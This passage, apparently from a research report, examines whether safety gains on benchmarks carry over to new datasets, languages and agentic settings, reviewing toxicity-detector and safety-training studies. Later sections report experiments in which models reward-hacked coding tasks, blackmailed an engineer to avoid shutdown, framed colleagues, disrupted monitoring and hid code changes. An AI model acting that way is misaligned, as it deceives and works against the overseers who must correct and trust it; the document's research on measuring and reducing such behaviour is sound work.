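Khosrowi's own criticism is that policy makers usually want to predict the effect of something that has not yet happened in the target, so it has left no traces there to examine. In the aflatoxin case, there were traces because people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds. A region that has never had free nets has no records of whether residents would hang them up or use them for fishing, as some people elsewhere have done. Officials could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents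 what they would do with a net. Khosrowi recommends such qualitative evidence but warns that people can be wrong about their own future behaviour or have reasons to misreport it.

### When testing the target is cheap

In describing the circle, Steel assumes that the target is hard to study. This is often false for a language model, because a developer with a random sample of the target's inputs can measure the gain directly. The benchmark may then be unnecessary, but that is not a problem, because the aim was to learn the gain in the target.

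Khosrowi (2021) argues that redundancy comes in degrees and proposes calling the problem a bind instead of a circle. The source experiment remains relevant to the extent that changing its result would change the conclusion or the confidence in it. In the running example, with 90% indirect requests in the target, the reweighted benchmark gave a gain of 5.4 points with a standard error of about 4.4. The benchmark's relevance is easy to calculate if the developer also tests some inputs from the target and averages the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

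| Inputs tested from the target | Standard error from those inputs alone | Weight on the benchmark estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 points | 54% |
| 2,000 | 1.5 points | 11% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 1% |

These figures use the unpaired formula and one response per input. They also assume that the reweighted estimate has no bias, which is the point in dispute. With 200 inputs, the benchmark still supplies about half the answer, so an error in its assumptions would substantially distort the result. With 20,000 inputs, such an error would hardly matter.

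The extrapolator's circle remains a problem when the developer cannot sample the target's inputs or when the outcome depends on people. Every effect that a model has on a chatbot user passes through its responses, so the response is the kind of late step in the causal chain that Steel recommends comparing. But if the outcome is what the user then believes or does, more steps follow the response, and rerunning the model does not reveal them.

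Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how large the gap can be between models' results when tested alone and people's results when using them. They wrote ten medical scenarios and asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in about 34%, no better than the control group.

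The 95% is for models answering from a complete written case, and the 34% is for people answering after a conversation with a model. The gap was much smaller for choosing the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly in about 56% of cases, and participants using them did so in about 44%.

Nature Asia (2026) reports that in 30 exchanges the researchers read closely, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading answers. Even a correct answer helps only if the user recognizes and accepts it. A full description of the symptoms is what Deaton and Cartwright call a support factor, and the models always received one when they were tested alone.

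A developer can replace users with a second language model and run thousands of conversations in the target's setting, but must then justify extrapolating from simulated people to real ones. Bean and colleagues found that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the difficulties real users had.

The study does not compare an older model with a newer one, so it does not show how a safety gain would change. Its three models also date from 2024, and the gap may be different with current ones. It does show that models can score high on complete written cases without measurably benefiting users. The same could happen with harmful requests. Suppose only a third of users could act on an unsafe answer, whichever model produced it. An 18-point drop in unsafe answers would then reduce usable harmful help by 6 points. To find that fraction, a developer would have to study people,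 as Bean and colleagues did. Even their participants worked from written scenarios rather than their own symptoms.

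## Toxicity detectors tested on other datasets

Toxicity detectors are among the few safety tools that researchers have repeatedly tested outside their own benchmarks. A detector labels a post toxic or acceptable, and online platforms use the labels to decide what to remove or send to a human moderator. Since about 2018, several teams have trained detectors on one collection of posts and tested them on others. The detectors classify text but do not write it, so these experiments do not measure how often a chatbot produces abuse. But some of them can show whether an improvement carries over, because they compare two detectors on the same posts, both from the collection used for training and from other collections. A higher score is better here, so the gain is the new detector's score minus the old one's.

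### How a toxicity dataset is made

Researchers building a toxicity dataset choose a platform, a way of finding posts, a definition of toxicity and a group of annotators. Finding toxic posts is difficult because abuse is rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain as few as ten. Some researchers start with a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive, such as comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Others search for words or topics that tend to attract abuse. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy did this for a widely used collection of about 16,000 tweets, many of which are about whether women should be football commentators.

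Datasets also differ in how they define toxicity. Annotators of a large set of Wikipedia comments marked a comment as toxic if it was likely to make someone leave the discussion. Waseem and Hovy labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither, using a list of criteria that included slurs and attempts to silence a minority. A polite tweet claiming that women don't understand football might be sexist by their criteria but not toxic by the Wikipedia definition.

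Some dataset makers use expert annotators and others pay crowd workers, who may misread posts from communities they don't know. *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) discusses a collection by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in which annotators labelled 2,161 tweets in African American English offensive or hateful because they contain the n-word, although the writers were using it informally among themselves. A detector that learns this mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it on test tweets from the same collection.

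If two datasets contain overlapping kinds of posts, reweighting can correct for differences in how the posts were found. Reweighting the old labels won't help if the datasets define toxicity differently, because the correct label for the same post can change. Moving to another platform can change both how posts are found and how toxicity is defined.

### Cross-dataset tests and macro-F1

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, review the early studies of this kind, and most of them report a score called macro-averaged F1, or macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of posts given the label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving the label that get it. The F1 for that label is

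F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. A rare label therefore counts as much as a common one. (One point below means 0.01 on this scale.)

Macro-F1 changes with the share of toxic posts even when the detector classifies every post as before. A broad detector may catch more toxic posts than a cautious one but also flag more acceptable posts by mistake.

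| Detector | Toxic posts caught | Acceptable posts flagged | Macro-F1 if half the posts are toxic | Macro-F1 if a tenth are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Cautious | 60% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The broad detector leads by about 7 points on the balanced dataset and trails by about 6 on the other. If only 1% of posts were toxic, its score would be 0.54. Reweighting can predict all of these results if the developer takes the share of toxic posts caught and the share of acceptable posts flagged, and uses them to recalculate the score for the new mix of posts, rather than averaging macro-F1 scores.

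### Four Twitter datasets

Swamy and colleagues trained detectors on four English-language Twitter datasets and tested each detector on all four. The datasets were the Waseem–Hovy and Davidson collections, one by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues, and OLID. The detectors were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. Swamy and colleagues merged all the abusive labels into one to make the datasets comparable.

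| Trained on | Share abusive | Tested on Waseem–Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy | 26% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 77% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 32% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Yin and Zubiaga summarize these results as drops of 2 to 30 points, but the range is wider. The Waseem–Hovy detector loses 35 points on the Davidson tweets, while the OLID detector scores 14 points higher on the Founta tweets than on OLID itself. That rise is a reason for caution about all such comparisons, because the change in score also depends on how difficult the other dataset is.

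Comparing detectors on the same test tweets removes this problem. On the Founta tweets, the OLID detector scores within 2 points of the detector trained on Founta, while the Waseem–Hovy detector scores 35 points lower. On the Davidson tweets, even the best detector trained on another dataset scores 18 points below the one trained on Davidson.

All four datasets come from Twitter, so a change of platform can't explain these gaps. Founta and OLID are probably similar because of how their makers found tweets. About 6,600 of the Founta tweets contain terms that OLID's makers searched for. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the larger gaps comes from different mixtures of cases and how much from different definitions of abuse. Merging the labels gave all four datasets the same two label names, but it didn't make their annotators use the same criteria.

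The table also shows that replacing the Founta detector with the Davidson detector raises the score by 9 points on the Waseem–Hovy tweets and lowers it by 6 on OLID. Whether the replacement helps depends on the target dataset, even though neither detector was trained on either one.

Researchers have disagreed about what makes a dataset good to train on. Swamy and colleagues credit a high share of abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues found that detectors carried over best when trained on datasets with low shares of abuse (10% and 14%), and they credit less biased sampling and a larger amount of explicit abuse. Yin and Zubiaga find no consistent answer across studies. The first two studies used four and six datasets, which differed in several ways at once. That is too few to settle the question, just as there were too few countries in the microcredit experiments.

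### A few authors and a few topics

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) reexamined two detectors with some of the best published scores for detecting hate speech, both above 0.93 on the Waseem–Hovy tweets. One combined a neural network with decision trees, and the other used a neural network alone. Arango and colleagues reproduced the scores, then found an error behind each.

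The decision-tree detector used word representations learned from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. For the other detector, each hateful tweet had been copied before the data was divided into training and test parts. Arango and colleagues calculate that, with three copies and 15% of the data set aside for testing, about 38% of hateful tweets would be in both parts. Only about 39% would be in the test part at all, so the detector would already have seen nearly every hateful tweet it was tested on. Correcting the errors lowered the scores to 0.73 and 0.80.

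On another Twitter dataset, SemEval 2019, both detectors scored about 0.47, more than 45 points below their published scores. Faulty evaluation on the original dataset accounts for 20 points of that drop for one detector and 15 for the other. The remaining drops of 26 and 32 points are approximate because the original test had three labels and the SemEval test had two.

Much of what remained came from who had written the tweets. One account had written 44% of the sexist tweets, and another had written 96% of the racist ones. A rule that flagged every tweet from these two accounts and no others would score 0.87, regardless of what the tweets said. When Arango and colleagues kept each author's tweets entirely in either the training set or the test set, the detectors scored 0.44 and 0.35. The platform, definition and annotators were unchanged, so the low scores came from the mix of tweets. This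 stricter test on the same dataset also predicted the SemEval scores much better than the original test had.

Reweighting can in principle correct for a dataset dominated by a few authors, but here only eight accounts had written any racist tweets, which left too little to reweight. Arango and colleagues instead limited each author to 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from the Davidson collection. On SemEval, the two detectors' F1 scores for the hateful label rose from about 0.22 each to 0.53 and 0.62, even though the new training set was half the size.

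Wiegand and colleagues found a similar problem with topics in the same dataset. The words most closely associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". They trained a simple word-based detector on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 such words from the original data lowered the detector's score on that dataset from 0.80 to 0.75.

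The cause is again the mixture of tweets in the dataset. Reweighting would also work poorly here, because there are almost no harmless tweets about football to give more weight to. Wiegand and colleagues recommend collecting some by sampling random tweets that contain the overrepresented words.

Their results also show that it is misleading to compare detectors by their scores on their own datasets. The Waseem–Hovy detector scored 0.80 on its own dataset and one trained on Facebook posts scored 0.70 on its own, but the Waseem–Hovy test was easier. The Facebook detector did better on three of the four datasets that neither was trained on.

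### From Wikipedia to Twitter

A toxicity detector can score as well overall on a new platform as on the one it was trained on. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a BERT detector on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from the Founta and Waseem–Hovy collections. Its macro-F1 was about 0.89 on both Wikipedia and Twitter.

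Although this overall level was stable, the detector's results varied widely by kind of toxic tweet. It caught 94% of the tweets labelled abusive, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. The overall score stayed high because 72% of the toxic tweets in the test were labelled abusive, the kind the detector caught most often. It caught about 80% of all toxic tweets in the test, but would catch about 54% if the four kinds were equally common. Reweighting the results for a different mixture works well here because the test contains plenty of tweets of each kind.

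The reason the detector missed so many sexist tweets is less clear. The Wikipedia annotators looked for comments that drive people away, a different definition from Waseem and Hovy's, but the Wikipedia comments also contained little sexism to learn from. The detector caught all the sexist tweets with openly abusive vocabulary, so the ones it missed were subtler, and the two datasets differ on these in both their definitions and the examples available. If the Wikipedia annotators labeled subtle sexism as acceptable, reweighting the Wikipedia results couldn't have revealed the problem.

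Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also looked for effects of the platform itself. They used software to sort the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics and found that 54% of the comments were mainly about running Wikipedia, such as editing, sources and deleted articles. They then removed the acceptable comments on those topics and retrained the detector. On Twitter, the retrained detector caught 2 to 5 points more of every kind of abuse and wrongly flagged slightly fewer normal tweets. Its macro-F1 rose by 2 points on Twitter and didn't change on Wikipedia.

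A developer who tested this change only on Wikipedia would have seen no gain and might have discarded it. By contrast, changing the ratio of toxic to normal comments made the detector catch more abuse but also flag more normal tweets. Macro-F1 hardly changed (0.896 with equal numbers and 0.899 with the original ratio), so it did not reveal this trade-off, which would matter a great deal to the people whose posts a platform removes.

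### Whether the better detector stays better

Most of these studies emphasize the drop in detectors' scores on other datasets, but if two detectors both lose 25 points, the better one keeps its whole lead. The studies' tables include a few pairs of detectors that let us check whether the better one keeps its lead, although few of the studies set out to check this.

In Arango and colleagues' corrected results, the neural network beat the decision-tree detector by 6.5 points on the dataset used for training but trailed it by 0.3 on SemEval. After they rebuilt the training data, the decision-tree detector led by 2.6 points on that data when no author appeared in both the training and test sets, but trailed by 2.5 on SemEval. Both times, a developer who chose the detector with the higher score on the training dataset would have gained nothing on SemEval, where it did worse. However, the SemEval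 margins are small, and these are only two comparisons.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) made a larger comparison in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, combining 13 datasets into one collection of 83,230 tweets. They trained four small language models on it and tested them on held-out tweets from twelve of the datasets. For the best model, TimeLMs, training on the combined data gave an average macro-F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for training on the best single dataset. The training data included tweets from every dataset in the test, so the 0.71 doesn't show how well the model would do on a new dataset.

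To test the models on data from outside the original datasets, the researchers collected new tweets from 2022 about International Women's Day and the international day against homophobia. They also trained each model on a much smaller sample of the combined data, of between 1,146 and 5,290 tweets, half of them hateful.

| Model | Home score, all data | New tweets, all data | Home score, small balanced sample | New tweets, small balanced sample |
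|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLMs | 0.707 | 0.637 | 0.640 | 0.706 |
| BERTweet | 0.701 | 0.610 | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| RoBERTa | 0.697 | 0.562 | 0.628 | 0.783 |
| BERT | 0.679 | 0.507 | 0.614 | 0.609 |

When trained on all the training data, the four models rank in the same order on the new tweets as on the original dataset. All four score lower on the new tweets, but TimeLMs' lead over BERT grows from 3 points to 13. This is the clearest case in which the detector that does better on its original dataset also does better on another.

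But training on all the data instead of the small balanced sample improves every model on test data from the same dataset, by 1.5 to 6.9 points, and makes every model worse on the new tweets, by 7 to 22 points. The new tweets are weak evidence because there are only 171 of them and one person labelled them all. Only 20 are hateful, so catching one more raises recall for that label by 5 points. Still, all four models show the same reversal, which is a reason not to assume that an improvement on one dataset will carry over to others.

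Machine-learning researchers have a name, accuracy on the line, for the regular pattern in the first two columns. They plot many models on a graph, with accuracy on the original dataset along one axis and accuracy on a new dataset along the other. For many pairs of datasets, most of them image collections, the points lie close to a rising straight line. If

score elsewhere = a + b × score at home,

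then two models that differ by g points at home differ by b × g points elsewhere. The constant a lowers or raises every score equally, so it has no effect on the gain. A line with positive b preserves the sign of every gain, but the size stays the same only if b is 1. If every detector lost 25 points, for example, b would be 1 and a would be −0.25.

The pattern doesn't hold for every pair of datasets. The relation is weak on a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. It can even be negative if models improve on the original dataset by relying on clues that are useless or misleading elsewhere. The Waseem–Hovy tweets contained two such clues, the author's identity and mentions of football. A detector that relied on them more would score higher on those tweets but flag more harmless posts by sports fans elsewhere.

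A linear relationship between scores on two datasets may also hold only among models with the same training data. For the four detectors that Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained on everything, the correlation between home scores and scores on the new tweets is 0.97. When the four detectors trained on small samples are included, the correlation across all eight is −0.44. A developer who changes a model's safety training is changing the data, so the new model may not fit a line drawn through older models that had similar training to one another.

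### Language-model detectors since 2023

Larger language models were trained on far more varied text than the early detectors, so they might depend less on any one dataset. In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier on the internal representations of two language models with 7 billion parameters. They reported F1 scores between 0.95 and 1 on datasets other than the training one. Scores that high would nearly solve the problem of detectors doing worse on new datasets.

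Those scores are probably too high. For each target dataset, the published score is the best from several training sets, chosen after the results were known. Nasir and colleagues suspect that the language models' pretraining data included some of the test data, and they question the validity of their own results. Later tests haven't produced similar scores.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, returned to a small multilingual version of BERT because platforms receive so many posts that they need detectors that take little compute. They trained it on OLID and tested it on the MLMA dataset. Macro-F1 on English posts fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on MLMA, and the MLMA scores were 0.366 in French and 0.254 in Arabic. Since the English drop involved no change of language, they subtracted it from the French and Arabic drops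 and concluded that the dataset matters more than the language. They attributed the dataset effect mainly to different annotation standards.

The English fall also comes partly from a different mix of posts, which their subtraction doesn't separate out. Offensive posts make up 28% of OLID's test tweets but 88% of the English MLMA posts. On OLID, the detector caught 67.9% of offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it correctly accepted about 90% of the inoffensive ones. If both rates had stayed the same, the MLMA mix alone would have lowered macro-F1 to about 0.61. A developer could therefore have predicted roughly half of the 36-point fall by reweighting the OLID results to match MLMA's mix, without running the detector on any MLMA posts.

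The other half of the fall happened because the detector's behaviour on each label got worse. MLMA was collected by searching for words about group identity, and it contains many posts that express prejudice without swearing. Ren and colleagues also had to convert MLMA's labels, and they counted a post as offensive if it had any label other than "normal", including "fearful". This half of the fall could therefore come from subtler posts, a wider definition of "offensive" or both, and reweighting by label corrects for neither. The detector scored 0.431, which is worse than the 0.47 that a rule calling every post offensive would score.

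They also tried to repair the detector by training it further on 500 English MLMA posts. Over three attempts, this raised the MLMA score by an average of 8 points but lowered the OLID score by an average of 36, with OLID scores ranging from 0.25 to 0.69. Training on both datasets together raised the MLMA score slightly more, by 8 to 11 points, and lowered the OLID score by only 3 to 4 points. A developer who tested only on MLMA would have had little reason to prefer the second method.

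### The gain from training on 36 datasets

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser's *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on gains. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. They then compared it with the same model before this training, using identical prompts, on 17 tasks from nine of those datasets.

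To test generalization, they repeated the training nine times, each time leaving out the training data of one test dataset. The test posts and the old model stay the same, and the only difference is whether the new model has seen examples from that dataset. Differences in difficulty between datasets, which complicate most of the earlier comparisons, therefore can't affect the result.

The table below groups some of their scores, most of them macro-F1, by type of task. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as a general-purpose comparison without special training.

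| Tasks | Qwen3 before training | Trained without the test dataset | Trained with it | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Is the post harmful? (5 tasks) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Is the post aimed at someone? (3 tasks) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The average gain is 20 points when the training data includes examples from the test dataset and 6 points when it does not. The usual measurement, on held-out posts from datasets used in training, would therefore overestimate the gain on a new dataset by a factor of about three. Without examples from the test dataset, the gain is still positive on 11 of the 17 tasks.

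How much survives depends on the task. For the basic question of whether a post is harmful, about half of the gain remains (6 points out of 11). For the question of whether a post is aimed at someone, a gain of 10 points becomes a loss of 10. Edman and colleagues suggest that annotation guidelines or collection methods may differ between the three datasets that ask this question. In one of them, 51% of the training examples are targeted, and in the others 85% and 88%. (The score for the first dataset also includes a second question that appears nowhere else in the training data.)

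A new platform probably doesn't explain most of this loss, because Twitter supplied most of the test datasets and many of the remaining training datasets. The part of the gain that didn't carry over more plausibly came from learning how each dataset's annotators decided what to label toxic. That knowledge helps only a platform that adopts the same definition. Reweighting can't convert one definition into another, but a language model can take a new definition in its instructions. Edman and colleagues didn't test this because many of the datasets came without their annotators' guidelines.

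The specialized model's advantage over GPT-5 mini also depends on whether its training included examples from the test dataset, which matters to someone choosing between the two. It leads by 15 points on average and wins 14 of the 17 tasks with those examples, but leads by 1 point and wins 8 without them. Larger specialized models might keep more of their lead, since the 32-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than the 4-billion one, but Edman and colleagues report the leave-one-out results only for the smaller model. They also note that better prompts might have improved the untrained model, which would make both gains smaller.

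The gain often disappeared in other languages. The model had learned only from English examples, and it generally did worse on classification tasks in other languages than it had before the training. It was especially poor at recognizing slurs, which differ between languages, but it still accepted nearly all harmless posts. The same model trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset did better in those languages. More training on the English data had raised the English scores but lowered the others, a decline that an English benchmark couldn't have shown.

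### Guardrails for chatbots

Developers now use similar detectors, called guardrails, to check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. They cover a wider range of harms than the older datasets, which mostly cover insults and hate speech. The review *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) still describes much toxicity research as limited to one platform or language, with no guarantee that the detectors will work on another.

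Two recent benchmarks find similar unevenness in guardrails. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 of them on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains and found that they tend to specialize, doing better in some domains than in others. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, assembled 32,460 examples with human labels in 15 categories of harm. They argue that different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and that these are hard to fit into one model, so learning one interferes with another. Their own system, which sends threats to specialized detectors, outperformed strong existing guardrails on categories of harm and in tests outside its training domains.

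If different guardrails do best in different domains, reweighting a benchmark's domains to match a company's traffic may well change which guardrail ranks first. The company still needs a benchmark that covers those domains and uses a definition of harm close to its own.

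## Safety training tested in other languages, tasks and settings

As with toxicity detectors, a benchmark that resembles the training data may exaggerate the gain from safety training. The most useful experiments therefore train a language model on one kind of prompt and test it before and after training on another. Some found that safety also improved in languages left out of the training. Others found that a model that behaved well in chats still misbehaved when it had tools.

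### English training and toxicity in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models on 24,576 English examples. Each example paired a toxic continuation of a prompt with an acceptable one, and the training made the acceptable one relatively more likely. They tested the models on prompts in 17 languages from RTP-LX, a collection designed to elicit toxic text. Some of the prompts were professional translations from English, and others targeted a particular culture. The models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated them for toxicity.

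The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before English training | After | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 42.9 points |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 39.3 points |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 34.7 points |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 34.1 points |
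| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 44.1 points |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 33.6 points |

Llama 3 improved most in percentage points, but mGPT improved more in relative terms, by 92% compared with 69%. Li, Yong and Bach adjusted every parameter of the two smallest models but less than 2% of the parameters of the others, which probably explains why the larger models kept more of their toxicity. The models were continuing text rather than answering requests, so the experiment has no refusal rate. The main drawback of the training was that all six models became less fluent, according to an automatic measure.

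To explain the result, the researchers examined mGPT's feed-forward layers, which contain 196,608 units. Each unit responds to a pattern in the text and makes certain words more likely. Using English text, the researchers found 36 active units that promoted toxic words. These units promoted words from several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. Turning down only these 36 units cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also reduced the units' activity in every language.

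Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's original training data. Across languages, the relative reduction in toxicity correlated (0.73) with how well mGPT's internal representations matched sentences to their English translations. A developer could calculate this match for a new language before testing safety behaviour in it.

Perspective API covers only languages with at least a moderate amount of available text, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a language such as Zulu. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of safety training. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of available text. So a developer whose English training made a model refuse more harmful requests can't use the toxicity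 result to predict the gain in Chinese.

### From chats to agentic tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained models at the AI company Anthropic on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Safety training on ordinary chats then made them behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out work over many steps. A developer who tested only chats would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

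Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the cheating stage with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Many of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, disrupted monitoring in 4% and gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of open-ended questions. Safety training could therefore reduce this model's misbehaviour by up to 65 percentage points on the framing test but by at most 2.5 on the open-ended questions.

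Anthropic found a similar gap in its own products. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Misbehaviour fell during later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its attempts, so they concluded that the safety training had left a gap, rather than that other parts of the training were accidentally rewarding such behaviour.

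### Teaching reasons and principles

Kutasov and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour | Safety gain |
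|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% | – |
| Acting well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% | 7 points |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% | 19 points |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% | 21 points |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% | 21 points |

Training on nearly 10,000 demonstrations of good behaviour in dilemmas resembling the test removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Adding the reasons for the behaviour removed most of the rest. Training on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice achieved the same gain with about 1/28 as much data, even though these conversations look much less like the test.

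Kutasov and colleagues compared many training datasets on these scenarios, so some of the best results may be partly due to selection. A broader automated audit is a better check. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

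A model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, combined the two approaches. They trained models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on single-turn chats that followed those principles, and tested them as email agents at a company about to replace them. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48% and 14%. With enough of these chats, adding the documents no longer gave the second model an advantage, because both methods nearly eliminated the misbehaviour.

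Explaining the values behind a rule and adding more detailed subrules both helped training generalize. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions, equal in length, one with explanations and one with subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of its cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

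OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AI systems act well, a second on documents in which they act badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good behavior did best and the one trained on bad behavior did worst. On more realistic chats, those two models scored about the same, and both did better than the third. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

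OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI in each scenario chose as it did, so giving reasons does not by itself guarantee a broad gain. The lack of a broad gain may be due to the missing safety training, because Li, Wichers and colleagues found that neither documents nor chats alone came close to the result of combining them. But the experiments also used different models, documents and tests, so the cause remains uncertain.

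A model that very rarely resorts to blackmail may still misbehave in other agentic tasks. In 2026, after its progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic reported further failures in a wider range of simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

A safety gain must also last through any later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools and found that 84% of the gain remained after the models were trained to be more helpful. However, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that training models to use a search engine made their search queries up to 68.6% less safe under one test condition. A benchmark result from before a model's last stage of training may therefore not hold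 for the model that users receive.

### Safety facts in ordinary questions

A model that can state a safety fact may still fail to mention it when a user doesn't ask about safety. For example, if a parent packing melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch asks what else to include, a safe answer would begin by warning that melon balls are a choking hazard. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tests this with 104 facts from reputable organizations and 10,428 prompts in seven domains, such as medicine and outdoor activities. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on only 58% of the facts. Performance was only weakly related to general capability or the computing power used in training, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will apply these facts more reliably.

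Those results measure each model's safety, but not how much training improves it. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to measure transfer. They trained three models on 5,616 prompts from some domains and tested them on 5,681 prompts from the others. One copy of each model was given the relevant fact along with the question. The copy in training was given only the question and was trained to make its own responses more like those the informed copy would give.

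For two of the three models, this method worked better in the new domains than training on a fixed set of good answers, and for the third it worked equally well. Han and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed answers tends to memorize their surface form. The new method made one model, Llama 3.1, too cautious about a few of the facts, so its score on harmless questions from the same domains fell from 0.89 to 0.81 (1 is perfect). The other two models scored at least as well on these questions as before.

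Han and colleagues also trained models not to agree with users' mistakes. The training data contained 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions. In each pair, a user pushed a wrong answer in one question but not in the other. On 6,000 new pairs, the models gave the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time, down from 15.4% before training. Training on fixed answers lowered the rate only to 11.2%. The new questions had the same format and covered the same 57 subjects as the training questions, so the result is evidence that the improvement carries over to unseen questions, but not that it carries over to new kinds of conversation.

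### Methods chosen on one benchmark or several

Developers often try many training methods and keep the one with the best benchmark score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to do this for ten safety problems, including deception and prompt injection (a model obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes). The agents proposed training methods for small open models and tried to improve the models' scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. The researchers then tested the methods on another benchmark the agents had not seen.

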